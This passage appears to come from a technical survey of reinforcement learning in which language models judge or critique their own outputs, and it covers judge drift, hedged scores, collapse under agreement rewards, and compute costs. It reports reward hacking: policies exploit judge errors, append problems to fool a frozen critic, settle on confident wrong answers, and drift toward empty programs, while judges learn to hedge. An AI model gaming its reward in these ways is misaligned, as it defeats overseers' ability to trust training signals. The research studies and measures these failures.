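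Dash and colleagues attribute this to the second term of the gradient and to biases that the policy and judge share. Because of these shared biases, the policy may be most confident in approving the mistakes it makes most easily. A judge can therefore do well on a general test and still do badly on the policy's own responses.

In another of their runs, the judge was a frozen copy of the initial policy. Accuracy didn't collapse, but after 200 updates it was 73.83%, almost exactly where it started. With the same checklists, a separate 20B judge raised accuracy to 82.41%.

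A frozen copy of the policy can be a useful judge on other tasks. In the token-reward method of Zhang and colleagues, a 1.5B policy improved from 32.2 to 44.5 on medical questions with its initial copy as the judge. With outside judges of 7B to 30B instead, the policy scored between 43.7 and 45.9. Each question came with its own criteria, so the judge didn't have to decide what a good answer should contain.

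### Labels, replay and a penalty on approval

To keep a changing judge accurate, Dash and colleagues add two parts to the objective:

J = J(responses) + λᵥ × J(judging) − λₚ × J(approval)

The first part is the checklist reward. The second rewards the judge for verdicts that match labels, and the third penalises approval of responses that failed. The constants λᵥ and λₚ weight the second and third parts.

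Some of the labels come from a fixed set of examples with known answers. These examples define what it means to meet a requirement, independently of what the policy tends to write. But they don't cover the mistakes it picks up during training, so the researchers also replay the policy's recent responses to the judge.

The replayed responses have no labels, so the method labels them using the judge's repeated votes. A response becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes approve it and a negative one if at most 37.5% do. With eight votes, six or more approvals make a positive example, three or fewer make a negative one, and the method leaves out responses with four or five. Replay keeps the judge's training data up to date, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in nearly every vote, because the votes would turn that mistake into a label.

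When a response fails at least one item, the penalty makes the judge less likely to approve any item of that response that received at least one vote in favour. Suppose a response has the three required bullet points about Paris but uses the forbidden word "travel". The penalty discourages the judge from overlooking the forbidden word, but also from correctly approving the bullet points. This may be why a large penalty works less well.

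The researchers tested four versions for 100 updates each:

| Training | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, three votes per item, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Replay added | 76.27% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02% |

The last three changes each add less than one percentage point, which is little on a test of 541 prompts. The benefit of extra votes may also come partly from the pass rule. An item passes if at least 75% of its votes are in favor, so it needs all three votes out of three but only six out of eight. If the judge independently approves a satisfied item 80% of the time, the item passes 51% of the time with three votes and 80% of the time with eight. An item that the judge approves 40% of the time passes 6% of the time with three votes and 5% with eight.

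All four versions use labelled examples and a penalty, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of removing either one. Training also stopped after 100 updates, while the untreated run took 400 to reach its low point. The full method improved the policy over this short run, but a longer run is needed to test whether it prevents the collapse. The method's gain of about three points is also much smaller than the gain from the separate 20B judge.

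### Hedged scores and empty solutions

A judge can go wrong even when its reward depends on the ground truth. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4B policy to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Unit tests determine the reward for writing programs and show whether each program is correct. The policy's reward for judging depends on how close its scores are to those test results.

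The judge gives each program a score v between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A natural reward for scoring one program is 1 − |v − y|. A score of 0.5 then gets a reward of 0.5 whether the program passes or fails, and the judge learned to give this score to every program. Singh and colleagues call this the "safe bet collapse".

They prevented it by rewarding a score only if it is within 0.2 of the truth, so a correct program must be given at least 0.8 and an incorrect one at most 0.2. The table gives the average reward for scoring a program that has a 60% chance of being correct.

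| Score | Without the threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without the threshold, hedging guaranteed the judge half the maximum reward without any checking, though it was not the best choice on average. The threshold removes that option, but it also forces the judge to give a score near 0 or 1 even when it can't tell whether the program works.

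The second collapse affected the programs. The policy could drift towards empty or obviously wrong ones because they were easy to judge. If both programs in a pair are wrong, the judge gets the full reward by scoring both 0, which is easiest when both are empty. An empty program gets no reward from the unit tests, so the drift presumably came through the shared weights and the combined objective.

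The remedy is to train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. If the policy writes only empty programs, no such pair exists, so the judge can't earn a reward. The drawback is that the judge isn't trained on problems where every attempt failed, which is where false approval would do the most damage.

With both rules in place, the policy trained on writing and judging together solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt on three programming benchmarks than a policy trained only to write programs. Sharing weights can therefore be useful when an outside test determines both rewards.

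Comparing programs in pairs also helps with a milder form of leniency. In one example, an untrained judge scored 16 programs separately and gave 12 of them the top score of 10, although only four were correct. If these scores were used as rewards, most of the wrong programs would get the same reward as the correct ones. When the judge compared programs in pairs, it picked out a correct one.

### Rewarding agreement

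A policy can also supply its own reward without writing critiques. *ScalePRM* tested a reward based on agreement. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and each solution that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. At first, this worked about as well as training on known answers. After 150 updates, training collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

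Suppose six of the 16 solutions answer 12, five answer 9, and the other five each give a different answer. Even if 9 is correct, the reward goes to the six solutions that answer 12. The update makes 12 more common and so more likely to win the next vote. Once all 16 solutions answer 12, GRPO has no signal to move the policy away from the wrong answer on that problem.

Rewarding agreement works early on because the most common answer is often right, so the reward mostly reinforces correct answers. However, the method cannot distinguish correct answers from common mistakes. The same researchers used majority votes more successfully to label their critic's training data. They collected those votes before reinforcement learning began, so the policy could not influence them.

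*ScalePRM* reports a similar failure for Intuitor, a method that rewards a policy for confidence in its own output. The policy's reward rose throughout training, but after 150 updates its accuracy on three mathematics test sets collapsed, even with 16 attempts at each problem. The policy had learned to give wrong answers confidently. Neither method has a judge that could become more lenient, so a policy can corrupt a self-supplied reward through its answers alone.

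### Freezing the judge and refreshing it

If shared weights make the judge drift, an obvious solution is to freeze a copy of it. Chen and Pan compared a frozen copy with a judge that kept sharing the policy's weights, using five training runs for each. They evaluated the images on GenEval and DPG-Bench, two benchmarks that measure how well images match their prompts.

| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
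|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change in DPG-Bench | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Final accuracy on the fixed image pairs | 0.812 | 0.630 |

Most of the damage occurred even when the judge was frozen, because the policy learned to exploit mistakes the judge made from the start. Sharing weights made the result worse. In all five shared runs, the judge's score and outside judges' scores moved further apart than in any frozen run.

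The images still looked normal, but in one, a white truck had become a van, and in another, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer. A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to penalise the policy for moving away from its initial behaviour. In this experiment, penalties weak enough to let the policy learn did not prevent the damage, and stronger ones stopped it from learning.

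The frozen judge also became worse at judging the policy's current images. Chen and Pan measured how closely its ranking agreed with that of three outside models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy changed. This is more direct evidence than the experiments with separate critics that a frozen judge can go stale. But the policy was also learning to exploit this judge, so the fall reflects both unfamiliar images and images that the judge overrates.

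Chen and Pan then trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 updates, refreshing the judge between rounds. In each refresh, they trained the judge on the policy's latest images, using its own verdicts as labels, and then froze it again. Agreement recovered a little after each refresh and then fell again, and its peak declined from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. The refresh gave the judge recent images but no new information about which of them were good. If the judge scored a van too highly when the image should have shown a truck, training on that verdict reinforced the error.

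Chen and Pan got better results when outside models supplied some of the scores. They let the judge follow the policy for 250 updates and then locked it. With the locked judge alone, the GenEval score fell from 49.5 to 44.9. When outside models scored one image in 16 after the lock, it rose to 54.4. The final version of the method reached 60.2. It also prioritized images whose score from the current shared judge most exceeded the locked judge's score, and it judged each image at several levels of added noise.

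None of these studies shows what happens when a policy rewards its own reasoning steps without using known answers. Chen and Pan studied image generation, and Dash and colleagues studied instruction following, so neither measured drift in step rewards for reasoning. V1 judges whole programs, and the agreement reward in ScalePRM depends only on final answers. Xu and colleagues came closer by using a policy's own step verdicts to reward its mathematical reasoning, but their training still relied on known answers.

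The same mechanism should apply to steps, because the same weights produce both a step and the rationale about it. How fast the judge would drift is unknown. Step verdicts might drift more easily than answer verdicts, since fewer outside labels exist to correct them.

### Signs of drift

The approval rate is the easiest sign to monitor, but it should also rise when the policy improves. It becomes informative when researchers compare it with checked accuracy. Suppose they check 200 recent solutions at two points in training:

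| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions the policy approves | 110 (55%) | 180 (90%) |
| Solutions that are right | 100 (50%) | 90 (45%) |
| Wrong solutions it approves | 20 of 100 | 92 of 110 |

The gap between the approval rate and accuracy grows from 5 to 45 percentage points because the policy now approves 84% of its wrong solutions, up from 20% (last row). Researchers need this rate as well as the gap, since a judge that approved 50 wrong solutions and rejected 50 right ones would show no gap.

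A reward close to its maximum is also a reason to check accuracy. If the reward is much higher than the accuracy, it has become unreliable, but the judge has not necessarily changed. In *ScalePRM*, the policy fooled a frozen critic by appending problems.

Testing the judge on the same labelled examples throughout training can separate these causes. If its accuracy on them falls, the judge itself has got worse. Researchers also need labels for the policy's latest outputs, because accuracy on fixed examples may not carry over to new ones. In Chen and Pan's experiment, a frozen judge's accuracy on its fixed pairs stayed at 0.812 while its agreement with outside judges on new images fell to 0.18. Comparing the current judge with a frozen copy needs no labels, but it shows only that the judge has changed, not whether its new verdicts are wrong.

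Other signs point to specific kinds of collapse. Scores that cluster around 0.5 suggest that the judge is hedging, and a growing share of empty or very short solutions suggests that the policy is making them easy to judge. If more groups of solutions agree on one answer but accuracy doesn't rise to match, the policy may be settling on a common wrong answer. Varied outputs don't rule out a collapse, because the images in Chen and Pan's runs stayed diverse while their quality fell.

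For step rewards, checking final answers can miss the drift. If the judge comes to accept the cancelling in Solution A, it approves every step and the answer is still right, so the gap between reward and checked accuracy is zero. To detect the drift, people need to label individual steps, both in a fixed set of solutions that the judge scores throughout training and in a sample of the policy's latest solutions.

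## What does a generative critic cost in training?

A reward that needs no language model takes almost no time to compute. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards for 150 updates took about 11 seconds in total (0.003 hours). With a generative critic, researchers also have to label steps, train the critic on the labels, and run it on every solution the policy writes. They repeat the labelling and training only when they retrain the critic.

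### Labelling and critic training

Xiong and colleagues took about 14 days to label the chunks for the 7B StepWiser judge and 5 days to train it, both on eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 2,700 and 960 GPU-hours. By comparison, a whole GRPO run for a 4B policy in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) took 77 GPU-hours on similar GPUs. Labeling and training the judge took as much GPU time as about 47 such runs, so a critic like this is easier to justify if several policies can use it.

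Labelling takes many tokens because the policy writes 16 continuations after every chunk. The average solution has 768 tokens and 6.8 chunks. If the chunks are equally long, the parts remaining after each one add up to 2.9 solutions, so labelling one solution takes about 16 × 2.9 × 768 = 35,600 tokens, or 46 times the length of the solution itself. Splitting at blank lines gives 9.9 steps and would take about 52,000 tokens, so teaching the policy to mark its own chunks cuts the tokens needed for labelling by about a third.

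Labels from agreement among critiques can also be made with less compute, with some loss of accuracy. For *ScalePRM*, a 32B model wrote 16 verifications of each of 64,000 solutions, about a million texts in all. In a lighter version, the model wrote three texts per solution: a verification, a critique of it, and a text merging the two. The ProcessBench score fell from 67.5 to 65.8 for the critic that gives only verdicts, and from 65.7 to 62.1 for the one that writes rationales. Keeping the 16 verifications but using a 14B verifier gave 65.1.

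Some methods avoid these costs. Fan and colleagues train their critic on outcome labels, which a program can supply. CAPO and TP-GRPO use existing models as critics without training them, but those models have 72 and 32 billion parameters, so each critique takes more compute.

### A worked example of running the critic

Xiong and colleagues' figures don't include the compute needed to run the judge while a policy trains, but we can estimate it from the size of their solutions. Suppose the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and a critic the same size as the policy writes 300 tokens about each step. The 300-token figure is an assumption.

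- The policy writes 16 × 768 = 12,300 tokens.
- The critic writes 16 × 6.8 × 300 = 32,600 tokens.
- Each time the critic judges a step, it also reads the solution up to that point. With equally long steps, this adds up to 3.9 readings of each solution, or about 48,000 tokens per group.

The critic therefore writes 2.7 times as much as the policy. Reading takes less time per token than writing, because a model can read a whole text at once but writes one token at a time. The example leaves out the problem statement and the critic's instructions, which the critic also has to read.

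| Critic | Tokens written | Solution tokens read | Tokens written per policy token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critique per step | 32,600 | 48,000 | 2.7 |
| One critique per solution, 300 tokens on each step | 32,600 | 12,300 | 2.7 |
| One critique per solution, 300 tokens in total | 4,800 | 12,300 | 0.4 |
| Eight critiques per step | 261,000 | 48,000 to 383,000 | 21 |

A critic that judges a whole solution at once reads fewer tokens, but it writes fewer only if it also writes less about each step. Using eight votes per step multiplies the tokens written by eight, and it raised StepWiser's ProcessBench scores by only about two points or less. The figure for tokens read is a range because the eight critiques can either share one reading of the solution or each read it separately. A critic with twice as many parameters as the policy needs about twice as much computation per token, so writing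 the same number of tokens takes about as much computation as 65,300 tokens from the policy.

The amount of text a critic must generate grows quickly over a training run. *ScalePRM*'s policy generated about 272,000 solutions in one pass through its training problems. If these averaged 6.8 steps, a critic that judged every step separately would generate about 1.85 million critiques. StepWiser's judge generated about 3.3 million judgements during its own training, which had 800 updates, with 1,024 chunks per update and four judgements per chunk.

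Token counts overstate the extra time, however. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind V1) measured this for step rewards based on Monte Carlo continuations. Each update generated almost 12 times as many tokens as ordinary GRPO but took only about four times as long, because the GPUs could generate the continuations in large batches and the policy didn't have to train on them. Both reasons also apply to a frozen critic's text.

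### Measured overheads

Writing solutions already takes more GPU time than any other step in many runs. It accounted for about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours in the agent experiments of *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), and for 81% to 87% of the time per update in the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*. In the larger of the two *CantoneseLLM v2* models, most of that time went to a few solutions that ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. A critic could use the idle GPUs to check finished solutions while the last ones are still being written, so it would add less time to each update.

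Reported overheads for training policies with a language model as judge vary considerably. In *TRIAGE* (2026), the judge assesses each segment of an agent's attempt at a task, and one update takes about 1.9 times as long as with GRPO. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b to judge each round of a search, which increased training time by 33%, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. The judge also occupied a fifth GPU, so GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5, and reporting only training time would have understated the percentage increase by half.

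A separate GPU for the judge may also sit idle while the policy trains. In *Range-GRPO* (2026), the policy and the judge run in turn on the same four GPUs. Training took about as long as with a competing method that used five GPUs, including one for its reward model. This shows that sharing GPUs can work, but not how much compute the judge adds to checking answers.

The overhead is smaller when each output gets only one score. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) trained policies on open-ended writing and measured how much longer each update took than with a random reward. The increase was 6% for a reward model labelled "GRM", the usual abbreviation for a generative reward model.

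None of these figures comes from a critic that judges steps in mathematics. *ScalePRM* trained a policy with such a critic, which had twice as many parameters as the policy, but the paper reports only the type of GPU used, not the number of hours.

The extra computation can also lead to smaller experiments. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) normally used eight solutions per problem, but used only four when a score for the reasoning served as the reward, to save computation. GRPO compares the rewards of solutions to the same problem, and a smaller group is more likely to have no differences to compare. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, all the solutions get the same reward in 6% of groups of eight and 25% of groups of four.

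### More solutions or more checking?

The compute for a critic could instead pay for more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied this choice at test time, when a fixed model has to pick one answer to a problem. They compared majority voting among solutions with a generative verifier that judges each solution several times and picks the one with the highest average score. They measured compute as

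C = S × (1 + λ × V)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of verifications per solution, and λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. With their fine-tuned verifier, λ was 2. Checking four solutions 32 times each costs 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 units, which would pay for 260 solutions without any checking.

At equal compute, majority voting did better than the verifier at most budgets. The verifier looked efficient when the comparison counted solutions, because it matched majority voting with a quarter as many. On MATH problems, an 8B Llama model with the verifier needed eight times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B needed four times as much to match majority voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

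Verification helped more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the verifier almost doubled the success rate of majority voting, but used 256 times the compute. Singhi and colleagues also found that as the compute budget C grew, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, it should therefore be best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and verify each one about 2.5 times as often.

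This doesn't settle the question for training, because the verdicts were on whole solutions and majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. In RLVR, the alternative to a critic is an answer checker, which doesn't reward a wrong answer for being common, and the policy can keep learning from more solutions.

Singh and colleagues made the comparison in training, but with Monte Carlo rewards and simple learned formulas instead of a generative critic. They cut each solution at five places and sampled one, two or four continuations from each cut. A segment's credit was the change in the share of continuations that succeeded. The learned formulas predicted success from the policy's internal state. The table shows how much a 1.5B policy's accuracy differed from its accuracy under ordinary GRPO, in percentage points.

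| Step reward | Equal generated tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Formula, credit for changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Formula, predicted success as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The step reward with four continuations was 1.5 points ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates. But the same number of tokens allowed 584 updates with GRPO and only 50 with the step reward. The second formula was ahead when compute was measured in tokens but behind when it was measured in time, because fitting it made training take 23% to 24% longer.

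The critic in the worked example would write 73% of all generated tokens. The reward with one continuation per cut used 70% of its tokens on continuations and did worse than GRPO on both measures. A critic would have to provide more useful information than those continuations for a similar number of tokens. It might, since it can reject an invalid step that leads to the right answer, which continuations cannot. The experiments used short runs and models of at most 4B parameters, so a step reward might become worthwhile in a longer run. In one test with longer solutions, the reward with one continuation took 25% more training time to reach GRPO's final accuracy.

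*TRIAGE* reports a more favourable result for a language model judge. After 150 updates, its policy completed 87.5% of the household tasks in ALFWorld and scored 77.2 on WebShop, an online shopping test. Those updates took as long as 255 to 285 updates with GRPO, which was still below 85% on ALFWorld and 75 on WebShop after 300. The comparison is close to equal-time, but it doesn't count any extra hardware for the judge. GRPO had also nearly stopped improving by update 150, and the longer run changed only the number of updates. Singh and colleagues found that a better learning rate can add one or two points by itself, so a retuned GRPO might have closed part of the gap.

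### Ways to reduce the cost

Caching stores the critic's internal results for text it has already read. In the worked example, this could reduce the reading from 48,000 tokens to 12,300 without affecting the verdicts. The saving is smaller with StepWiser's prompt, which lists the earlier chunks first and puts the new one under a separate heading. The critic therefore has to read almost every chunk twice, once as the new chunk and once as part of the history, for a total of about 23,000 tokens. Caching does not reduce the 32,600 tokens that the critic writes.

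Halving the rationales to 150 tokens would save 16,300 tokens per group. The available measurements are for removing the rationale entirely, which lowered the ProcessBench score of StepWiser's 7B judge by 12.6 points but that of the 1.5B judge by only 1.9. Shortening the rationale may lower the score less than removing it, especially for a small critic that gains little from writing one.

Removing rationales can also waste solutions the policy has generated. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measured how often all solutions in a group received the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. With gpt-oss-20b judging a 1.7B policy's answers to medical questions, this happened in 6.2% of groups when the judge wrote a critique first and 38.8% when it gave only a verdict. With another policy and the same judge, both figures were 4.4%. A short trial with the actual policy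 and judge would show whether removing rationales has this effect.

The critic can also judge only some of the solutions. If the aim is to catch errors that answer checking misses, it can skip solutions with wrong answers. When 30% of the answers are right, this cuts its output from 32,600 tokens to 9,800, but GRPO still penalizes valid steps in failed solutions. VeriGate's rule, which uses step scores only when answer checking gives no signal, saves more on problems of moderate difficulty. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in only 0.3% of groups, but at a 5% success rate, all 16 are wrong in 44% of groups.

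The critic can also stop at the first step it rejects. If errors are equally likely at every step, it would write about 43% less on flawed solutions. But later steps would get no verdicts, so wrongly rejecting an early step would lose more of the training signal.

Researchers can also reduce the compute by distilling the critic, which means training another model to reproduce the critic's verdicts without the reasoning. The distilled model reads each solution once and writes almost nothing. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, an ordinary reward model added 8% to the time per update. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) derives a separate credit for every token from a reward model, which took 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO.

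*ScalePRM*'s verdict-only critic is close to a distilled critic, because it learned from the verdicts of a larger model that had written out its reasoning. The policy trained on this critic's rewards ended 7.1 points below the policy trained with rationales, a loss that the critic's ProcessBench score did not predict.

Using the policy as its own critic saves memory but not necessarily time. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) computes rewards from the policy's solutions without loading another model. Compared with a reward based on majority voting, peak memory per GPU hardly changed, at 60.3 GiB, but the time per update rose from 37.7 to 59.1 seconds. Writing critiques, which this method doesn't do, would take longer still. If the policy writes each critique directly after the step, as in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, it doesn't have to reread its solution, although the critiques make the text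 longer. Using the policy as critic can also lower accuracy considerably. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was 8.6 points lower with a frozen copy of the policy as judge than with a separate 20B model.
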